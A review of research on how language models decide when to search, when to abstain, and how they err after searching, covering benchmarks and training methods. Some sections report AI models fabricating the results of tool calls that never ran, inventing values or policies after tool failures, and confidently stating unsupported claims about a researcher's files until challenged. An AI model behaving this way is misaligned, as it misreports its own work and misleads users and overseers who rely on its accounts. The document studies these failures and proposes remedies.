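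On biographies, the share rose from 35.4% to 42.0%, but ConfQA declined to write 12.6% of them. If the average excludes those, part of the gain comes from skipping the people the model had learned least about. Giving the original Llama retrieved passages raised the share more, to 71.7% on LongFact and 44.9% on biographies.

Training directly on long answers has a larger effect. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that added 2 points for each correct fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so they trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the score. According to their theory, this network also guesses blindly about unfamiliar facts. They therefore trained it on answers from the same base model, whose statements about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so that its blind guesses would be low scores.

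With this reward model, the share of true facts rose from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. With a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, the share reached only 53% in biographies and 54% in plot summaries. The improved model tended to leave details out. When asked about the early puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy, while the improved one described a series of short films featuring puppets.

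The probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the other way round. When tested on short answers, probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below specialised probes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below specialised probes when tested on long answers, even with more training data. Most training sets for the search decision consist of short questions, so this asymmetry is a reason to include long answers. None of these experiments measured whether a model would stop to search partway through a long answer.

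### No search tool

A model trained to search selectively should also have learned which questions it can't answer alone. Gul and colleagues tested this with their MASH models, which they had trained with a penalty for searching. They removed the search engine and counted any attempt to search as an abstention. They compared MASH with methods that train a model to abstain, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The correct answer was ranked above "I abstain" for questions the model could answer, and "I abstain" was the better response for the rest.

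The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions. The last two columns give the share of questions declined, first among those the base model never got right, then among those it always got right.

| Method | Correct | Correct when it answers | Declined, never right | Declined, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH with OTC-Strict | 20.9% | 57.4% | 85.4% | 19.3% |
| DPO | 22.3% | 56.2% | 84.5% | 12.9% |
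| Fine-tuning on "I abstain" | 21.7% | 43.3% | 67.7% | 19.6% |
| Prompt with five examples | 23.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% | 15.6% |

MASH performed nearly as well as DPO without labels for what the model knew, and it clearly beat fine-tuning and prompting. A model trained with a simpler reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error) was abstaining on every question within 25 training steps.

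Gul and colleagues also tested HotPotQA-trained models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where most questions need only one fact. MASH declined 80% and 78% of the questions the base model never got right, and 28% and 26% of those it always got right. DPO declined slightly fewer of the unknown questions (77% and 72%) but far fewer of the known ones (9% and 5%), so its ability to tell the two apart carried over better.

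With the search engine back on, however, MASH answered 51.2% and 67.6% correctly, while DPO, which could only abstain, answered 24.4% and 41.6%. The OTC model without a warm start was less selective about when to search, trying to do so for about 90% of the questions it always got right, though this made it 3 to 4 points more accurate than MASH when search was available. A version of MASH trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions all need several facts, transferred well to HotPotQA but less well to questions that need only one fact.

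These results show that the model tends to try searching when it doesn't know the answer. They don't show that it would say "I don't know" if the prompt told it that no tool was available, because the software stops the model at the search call and records the call as an abstention. Developers would still need training examples without a tool.

### A different tool

Knowing when to ask for help could be useful with tools other than a search engine. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to ask stronger language models short questions. In their method, FLyBy, the small model starts on a problem itself. When it lacks some knowledge, it can write a question and choose one of three differently priced DeepSeek models to answer it. The stronger model isn't given the original problem, and the software rejects questions that copy too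 much of it, so the small model has to work out what it is missing.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on attempts in which a single question turned a failure into a success. Reinforcement learning then gives a correct answer 1 − λC points, where C is the attempt's relative cost and λ is the weight given to that cost. A wrong answer earns nothing, however low its cost.

The researchers tested the models on 1,158 problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge that Qwen3-4B solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, averaged over six tests.

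| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, given the tool without training | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to retrieve documents | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, always asks one question before reasoning | 34.1% |
| FLyBy-4B, supervised fine-tuning only | 36.4% |
| FLyBy-4B, with reinforcement learning | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% |

The problems were chosen based on Qwen3-4B's failures, which lowers that model's score and probably exaggerates the trained version's gain over it. But the trained version also did much better than the same model with an untrained tool. The improvement carried over to tests that supplied no training problems. The share of problems solved rose from 25.3% to 70.7% on the chemistry test ChemBench and from 15.7% to 35.4% on the medical test MedXpertQA.

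Lee and colleagues also checked whether FLyBy asks at useful moments. At each point where the model chose to ask, they compared letting it ask with making it continue reasoning, usually for up to 512 more tokens. Asking raised the chance of a correct answer by 5.3 points on average, while further reasoning made essentially no difference. Because they examined only the points where the model did ask, this shows that its questions were worthwhile, but not that it asked whenever it needed to.

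FLyBy learned with the same kind of tool it later used, so it shows that similar training works for other kinds of help, not that a habit of searching carries over to them. *TInR* (2026) studied models that choose among many tools, and every existing method it tested did worse on tools left out of training than on those included. Part of the difficulty is choosing the right tool and calling it correctly, so a model could recognise that it needs help and still fail to get it.

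## What goes wrong once the model searches

A model that searches at the right moment can still give a false answer. The question may have no answer, the results may be misleading, or the model's answer may go beyond what the results support. The answer may also include a made-up search result. Most of the remedies researchers have measured for these failures change the prompt or the surrounding software, and few involve training.

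### Questions without an answer

Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University built OverSearchQA to test whether a search tool makes models less likely to abstain when they should. It has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They took the unanswerable questions from existing datasets and matched them with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, so that a model could not tell the two kinds apart by topic or wording.

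Nine models answered the questions first without a search tool, and then with up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the averages in that order.

| Category | Unanswerable example | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
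| Underspecified | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
| All | | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

Search raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on answerable questions and lowered it by 7.0 on unanswerable ones. (The paper's text gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting values.) At these rates, a search tool increases the total number of correct responses unless more than about two thirds of the questions have no answer.

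One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the fall in abstention. It dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Search therefore did only modest harm to abstention in most of these models. Their bigger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions whether or not they could search.

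More reasoning made little difference to accuracy. When Xie and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions that could be chance. The cost per correct response nearly tripled. The number of searches seems to matter more. As they raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, but abstention kept falling.

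Poor search results also raised the cost per correct response. It was 3.6 times as high when six models searched noisy web text instead of Wikipedia, because they kept searching, yet they abstained about as often (50.1%, against 50.2% with Wikipedia). With live web search, abstention fell to 46.5%. Earlier turns in a conversation also affected abstention in GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested for this. It abstained less often on a final unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones, while after a run of unanswerable ones its abstention stayed steady or rose slightly.

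### Why a passage about the missing answer helps

A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup is likely to return pages about the host countries and past winners. Few of these pages will say that nobody has won it yet. The results resemble those of a search that missed an existing answer, so the model searches again or picks a name from the text. A passage saying that the tournament has not taken place gives the model a basis for abstaining.

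Xie and colleagues had a language model sort retrieved passages into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the retrieved passages seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated there was none. But only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated there was no answer.

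The comparison probably overstates the effect of the passages. Questions that return only passages of the second kind may concern famous unsolved problems, which a model would recognise as unanswerable anyway. The effect was smaller in a direct test, where adding ten synthetic passages of this kind to the collection for every question raised abstention by 3.6 points. The researchers suggest that the search engine ranked the new passages too low for them to have much effect.

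Changes to the prompt worked better. The table shows averages for six models.

| Remedy | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Tokens Per Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of abstaining in the prompt | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
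| Added passages saying there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The examples raised accuracy by 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lowered it by 1.8 points on answerable ones. They would therefore increase the total number of correct responses if more than about 12% of users' questions were unanswerable.

Even with these remedies, models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require changes to post-training, but they did not test any. The usual training data are unlikely to help, because the labelling procedure starts from questions with known answers, so it produces no unanswerable ones. A reward for matching an answer key also never favours abstaining.

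A developer would have to add such questions deliberately, with a different response for each category. For the 2030 World Cup, the model should say without searching that the tournament has not taken place. For the tigers, it should correct the premise. For Georgia, it should ask whether the user means the country or the US state, or give both capitals. The developer should pair each example with an answerable counterpart, or the model might learn to abstain whenever a question mentions a World Cup.

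An answer key needs regular updating when the answers change over time. One of OverSearchQA's answerable examples asks where the last World Cup was held and gives "Qatar" as the answer, which has been wrong since the 2026 tournament in North America.

### Results that answer the wrong question

A search sometimes returns a plausible answer to a different question, for example from a page about another person with the same name. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tests how often models pass on such answers. The experiment used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping instead of web search, so Gurram could calculate the correct result for most tasks.

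After a model wrote its first tool call, the software changed one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester, and ran the altered call. The model could notice the mistake only from the result. Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. The increase was 44.7 points where the altered call ran without an error message, but this is less reliable evidence of cause and effect because those runs were selected by what happened after the change.

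A panel of three language models graded the same runs and found an increase of only 2.5 points. The panel compared each answer with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", rather than with the correct temperature. If a judge like this provided the reward in reinforcement learning, the model would lose almost no reward for reporting Manchester's weather as London's.

Two methods from 2023, SAIL and RA-DIT, prepared models for bad search results by including useless passages in the training examples. SAIL added search results to ordinary instructions and used a separate classifier to mark each result as informative or distracting. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write out these judgements before answering. RA-DIT, from Meta, made several copies of each training question, each with a different retrieved passage in front of it and the same correct answer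 as its target. When a passage was useless, the model could reduce its loss only by ignoring the passage and relying on memory.

RA-DIT's target suits questions the model can answer from memory. If the model doesn't know the answer, a useless passage followed by the true answer trains it to state a fact it has no basis for, which Gekhman and colleagues found makes models less accurate. Training for search therefore needs targets that depend on both the passage and the model's knowledge:

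| | Passage contains the answer | Passage is useless or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Answer | Ignore the passage and answer from memory |
| Model does not know the answer | Answer from the passage | Search again, or say that the search found nothing |

Facts that change are an exception to the top right cell. A passage that contradicts the model's memory of such a fact may be newer, so the model should trust a recent, reliable source over what it remembers.

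Reinforcement learning with a real search engine exposes the model to both good and bad passages, so no one has to prepare the mixture. The model trained in *Search-R1* did better than an untrained model that always received retrieved passages. Some of that gain may come from learning to ignore bad passages, but much of it probably comes from better queries and repeated searches.

Filtering out bad runs afterwards is difficult. Gurram tested a monitor that used simple rules to detect suspicious runs and made the system abstain on them. It reduced the number of wrong answers, but no more than abstaining on the same number of runs at random would have.

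### Claims that the source does not support

Even when a search finds the right source, the model may add details that are not in it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test was told to cite a source for every factual claim.

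For the first three subjects, an automatic judge extracted individual claims and downloaded the cited sources, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was incorrect or the source did not support the claim. In one example, the model correctly cited the paper about the SimpleQA question set but said that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions and counted the whole response as a hallucination if it found even one.

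The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
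| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the average rate by 29% for the OpenAI model and by half for the Anthropic model, but each model did slightly worse with search in one subject. Models with search look much more reliable on short questions. Fan and colleagues note that the earlier GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly with web search.

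On research questions, search greatly reduced bad references but left many unsupported details. The share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with content their source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they often described papers they had not read in full. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, which may explain much of the difference between them.

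A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so these rates don't measure the share of false statements. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

Mistakes can also carry over from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again later in the conversation. So searching in the second turn may not correct an error from the first unless the model also checks what it has already written.

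To prevent unsupported claims, the training examples should show the model opening a source before describing it in detail, and leaving out anything the text doesn't confirm. In reinforcement learning, the reward should depend on each claim as well as the final answer. Fan and colleagues did not train a model this way. The nearest tested remedy is Kang and colleagues' reward for individual facts, which made long answers more accurate without search. The HalluHard judge could provide a similar reward for answers with citations. Checking ten responses, with about 120 claims between them, cost about $0.11 in search fees, plus the cost of running the judge model.

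### Stopping before the decisive check

A model may also state a conclusion without making one more call that would have settled the matter. Bronder (2026) studied this in *Why Didn't It Check?* using artificial tables of five candidates. The model had to decide whether exactly one candidate met the conditions, but one relevant entry was missing. The model was instructed to treat the missing entry as unknown, not false, and could look it up with one call.

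Qwen3-32B, an open model, gave a definite answer without the evidence in 33 of 512 responses. In one case, it reasoned that the missing entry could change the result, then treated the entry as a "no". Google's Gemma 4 looked up the entry all 512 times.

Bronder then continued the conversation in each of the 33 cases in three ways. The model withdrew its answer every time it received an entry that contradicted it. It kept its answer every time it received a supporting entry or a reply with no information, even though the uninformative reply also gave it another turn to reconsider. This suggests that the model needed the missing evidence, and that simply prompting it to think again would have done little.

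In a separate experiment with 64 cases, a program checked whether the missing entry could change the answer. If it could and the model had not made the call, the program made it. The model had given 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. After the extra calls, all 64 answers were correct. A reward based only on the final answer would have reinforced the 11 lucky guesses, so rewards for this kind of task should also require the model to have seen the necessary evidence.

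The program could identify the missing evidence because each table had a single gap and a known set of possible values. Open web searches are rarely this structured, so a developer would need another model to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

Newer models can make the same mistake in real work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported accurate figures from a researcher's files but also made three unsupported claims about the study's design, including one about what a script did. It stated these claims as confidently as the figures. It admitted inventing them only after the researcher challenged inconsistencies in what it said and checked the source documents rather than trusting its assurances. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

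### Reporting a search that never happened

Gurram also counted how often 13 models reported a tool's result when no tool had run. This happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These figures are minimums because Gurram detected the cases with simple rules, which can miss some.

Much of the problem came from the software, which did not stop the model at the end of a tool call. The model could write a call and a final answer in the same response, and the software then accepted the answer and never ran the call. Without a result to read, the model is still likely to continue the text with a plausible temperature or appointment time. The most direct remedy is to pause the model after every call, as ordinary search software does, and to reject any response that contains both a call and an answer.

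Careless grading can miss these invented results. By a rough text-matching rule, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 63.4% of 306 tasks. When Gurram checked the records of which calls had run and what they returned, the figure was 5.6%, because the model rarely ran its tools. Human annotators made the same mistake. Gurram examined 18 runs on which three annotators disagreed with the record-based check. In eight of them, the model had run no tool but had described a believable result. The annotators had only a description of each task and could not see the correct value.

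Fine-tuning examples that mention results from a search that never ran would teach a model that it can write "according to my search" without searching. A developer can catch many of these examples automatically by comparing each one's text with its record of tool calls, and then remove them. In reinforcement learning, the developer can run the same check on the model's responses and give zero reward to those that fail.

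### Reporting a result that never arrived

A tool can also run and return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for fictional values it could not know, such as bank balances and stock levels, and forced it to call a tool that always returned an unusable result. On the 688 questions in the main analysis, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest by their definition. In nearly all of these, the model stated a value without a warning, and in the rest it blamed an invented policy or restriction.

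How often responses were dishonest depended mainly on whether the tool returned an error message. When it did, none were dishonest. When it reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% were. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted values, 18.6% for outdated or unavailable ones and 8.1% for empty results. The definition of dishonesty includes repeating a corrupted value such as "#Zx!!" as if it were the balance, which would probably not fool anyone. An outdated value is more dangerous because it looks normal.

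Web search has similar silent failures. A page may load but contain only a login form, or a search may return an empty list without an error. Sethi and colleagues tested only internal business tools, so their rates may not apply to search. The training data for a search model should still include silent failures as well as explicit error messages.

Adding one sentence to the prompt reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. The sentence told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answered. This status line gives the model an explicit alternative to answering, and software can read it to decide whether to search again.

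Every result in this test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A developer who adds the status line to fine-tuning examples should therefore include both good and bad results, and check that the model still uses the good ones.

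## How current models with search tools behave

Most recent language models are designed to be able to use a search tool, as Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues note in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual tests from Google. The better models search for almost every question about recent news and almost never for common knowledge. Fewer tests cover less obvious cases, and most published results on searching are for models that are now about a year old.

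### Why developers train models to search

The plainest reason to search is that facts change after training ends. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. A chatbot can make this mistake by not searching or by finding an old page, so the model may need to get better at deciding when to search or at reading the results.

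Models also recall rare facts poorly, even facts they have very probably trained on. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 2,104 questions that reflect what people look up, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, and whose answers are all in Wikipedia. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5 55.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 30.5%. The questions are harder than typical ones because they kept only those that five open models had all answered incorrectly.

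Searching for everything would address both problems, but it takes time and money. The hardest questions take more time and money because models search several times. In a separate FACTS test of search, 15 models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. At $5 per 1,000 searches, that is 1.6 to 2.4 cents per question. A service that handles 100 million such questions a day would spend about $2 million a day on searches.

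A model that searches can also cite the pages it used, so users can open them and check the answer, which they can't do when the model answers from memory. However, Full Fact found that chatbots were inconsistent in attributing their claims to sources.

### What developers disclose about training

Meta has described the examples it used to teach Llama 3 when to search. OpenAI trains its models to use web search in ChatGPT and through its programming interface (API). Its gpt-oss documentation sets out the format of a search call, but the format doesn't determine when a model should search. If a model searches selectively, we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it learned to do so from labelled examples, a penalty for searching or something else.

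Behaviour depends on the model's setup as well as its training. A developer has to switch the search tool on, and can limit the number of searches and tell the model when to search. A product may also have its own rules. The search rates below therefore describe a model together with its tool and instructions.

### An audit of five commercial models

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, October 2026) audits five commercial models, each with its vendor's own search tool, on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are common knowledge, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November, come from news articles dated 17 or 18 November 2025. Pathirage and Srijomkwan believe these dates are after all five models' training data ends. Every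 question had a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer", so a model could always abstain.

They summarise each model's behaviour with two scores, both between −1 and 1. The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the news questions:

NAS = (aware responses − unaware responses) / news questions

When the model has a search tool, a response is "aware" if the model searched and answered correctly. It is "unaware" if, without searching, the model abstained, answered wrongly, or answered correctly for a reason that did not match a reference explanation. Other responses count as zero, including those where the model searched but failed to find the answer.

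The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) covers the common-knowledge questions:

KIS = (confident correct responses − wasteful responses) / common-knowledge questions

A response is "confident correct" if the model answered correctly without searching and gave a matching reason. It is "wasteful" if the model searched or abstained. The table shows the three models whose searches Pathirage and Srijomkwan could detect with some confidence.

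| | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge: searched | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| News: searched, correct | 77.0% | 77.5% | 19.9% |
| News: searched, abstained or wrong | 14.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| News: no search, correct | 5.5% | 5.5% | 22.0% |
| News: no search, abstained | 2.0% | 3.5% | 47.1% |
| News: no search, wrong | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| NAS | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.51 |
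| KIS | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions but on only 2 of the 200 common-knowledge questions. Grok's NAS is 0.775 for its correct searches minus 0.045 for the questions where it abstained or erred without searching.

Mistral Small searched too little. It did not search on 152 of the 191 news questions with usable results, and on 90 of those 152 it chose "Not enough information" even though its search tool might have found the answer. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. Its high rate of abstention suggests that it often detected a gap in its knowledge but did not search to fill it, though it may simply abstain readily.

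The KIS figures are weak evidence about searching. They fall short of 1 mainly because the language model used as a judge often marked the reason given for a correct answer as wrong. Nobody checked this judge against human graders. If every correct answer counts, whatever the reason given, all three models score between 0.97 and 0.99.

### Date words as a trigger

Some of this selectivity came from the wording of the questions. A time expression, such as a year, "November" or "recent", appeared in 117 of the 200 news questions but in only one of the common-knowledge questions. The table splits the news questions by whether they contained such an expression.

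| | Searched, with date words | Searched, without | NAS, with date words | NAS, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

A model can learn to base its decision to search on whether a question mentions a date, if most of its training examples of searching mention one. To prevent this, a developer could include questions that ask about recent events without mentioning a date, and questions that mention a date but concern well-known history.

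The missed searches were less harmful than they appear from the lower scores. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast together skipped the search on 37 news questions, nearly all of which had no date words. They answered 22 correctly, abstained on 11 and got 4 wrong. The multiple-choice format probably helped, since a model can rule out implausible options. Without options, more of the skipped searches might have led to false answers.

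The audit's questions also make the search decision easy. All five models answered at least 98.5% of the common-knowledge questions correctly without search, and the news was too recent for them to have learned. A model could do well by searching for anything that sounds like news, without any sense of what it knows. Questions about old but obscure facts, such as the number of Stanley Cups Dominik Hasek won, would test that sense better, but the audit has no set of them.

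### How far to trust the audit

Pathirage and Srijomkwan report several faults in their experiment. They meant to tell every model to search only for current information or for "obscure facts you do not know", but they later found from their code that GPT-5 mini had never received this instruction. Mistral Small had received it, so the instruction may explain part of the gap between the two models. It can't explain the whole gap, because Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction, along with a stray sentence about invoices, and still searched for 90% of the news questions.

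Pathirage and Srijomkwan could not interpret the search behaviour of the other two models. Their software recorded a search for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash every time, whether or not it had made one. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to search for 64% of the news questions, but abstained after 79 of those 124 searches. In 31 of those 79 cases, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. They suspect that the search results never reached the final answer, perhaps because output was limited to 100 tokens. The system prompt they quote also gave no date, so Haiku had no direct way to know it was already November 2025.

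Each model answered each question only once, so the results do not show how much its decisions vary between attempts. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and some are faulty. A few refer to "the article" without naming it, and one relies on 18 November 2025 being a Sunday, when it was a Tuesday. Such questions probably explain some of the cases where a model searched and then abstained. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the audit gives no direct evidence about GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5.

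### Questions that need several searches

FACTS Search uses 1,884 questions to test how well models search once they decide to. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine, Brave, and the same description of the tool. This removes one weakness of the audit, in which each vendor supplied its own search tool.

Most of the questions need more than one fact. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*), which requires finding out who created the series and comparing the release dates of the films that person wrote. People wrote 328 of the questions, and software generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. With search, the same model answered 60.0% of the remaining questions correctly.

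The table compares six models on these questions and on the questions about Wikipedia facts that they had to answer from memory. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Memory test: correct | Search test: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 4.28 |
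| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 4.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 3.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 3.34 |

The two tests have different questions, so the difference between the two accuracy columns does not measure how much search helps. Still, search seems to make up for much of a weak memory. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranged from 15.7% to 76.4% on the memory test, but only from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search test. GPT-5 mini scored far lower than GPT-5.1 on the memory test but higher on the search test.

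How often a model searches is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 searched about equally often, but Gemini's accuracy was 21 points higher. GPT-5.1 was also less accurate than the older GPT-5, so a newer version of a model isn't necessarily better at searching.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the fewest wrong answers in the table, partly because they declined to answer more often when their searches failed. Grok 4 gave more correct answers than Claude, but with a penalty of one point for each error, Claude would score 63.3 per hundred questions and Grok 56.0.

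FACTS Search can't measure over-searching on easy questions, because Cheng and colleagues chose questions meant to require a search. Google's role may have affected the ranking. The team used Gemini models to filter out easy questions, which could put related models at a disadvantage, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the answers, which could favour those models.

### Guessing without a search tool

More recent figures exist for what models do when they have no tools. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main measure of guessing is the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

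hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false.

Google's models guessed far less than their competitors in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guessing rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude and GPT figures are for maximum reasoning effort.

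The rate depends on the setting as well as the model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort.

A high rate can go with few wrong answers if the model knows a lot. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With this formula, the firm's figures for accuracy, net score and hallucination rate give a rough breakdown of all the questions:

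| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score of any model, guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. But there are few such questions, so its wrong answers make up about 12% of the total. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right and fewer wrong.

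If each model searched only for the questions in the third column, and 85% of its searches succeeded, Gemini 4 Carbon would answer about 90% of all questions correctly, Claude Fable 5.2 about 87% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 80%. Gemini would gain more from recognizing when not to rely on memory than Claude gains from its extra knowledge.

Real models may not behave this way, because a model that guesses when it has no search tool may search when it has one. In the audit by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini answered half of the news questions when it couldn't search, but searched for 92% of them when it could. Mistral Small abstained on 43% of the questions without a tool, but searched for only 20% with one. A model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience therefore measures its guessing without tools and is a weak guide to whether it will search when it can.

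The 2026 rates also can't be compared directly with earlier ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Most models' net scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed.

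### Error rates from OpenAI

A laboratory can measure errors on the questions its users really ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives figures for four models that could all search the web:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
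| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of incorrect claims was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for the older o3. The newer model made nearly as many correct claims per response, so it did not lower its share of incorrect claims by leaving out most of what o3 would have said. Both models had access to search, so that can't explain the improvement. The newer model may have had more knowledge, searched at better times or interpreted the results more accurately, but these figures do not show how much each contributed.

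To measure the effect of search, a developer needs results for the same model with browsing on and off, as in the HalluHard test. OpenAI's chart includes only results with browsing on.

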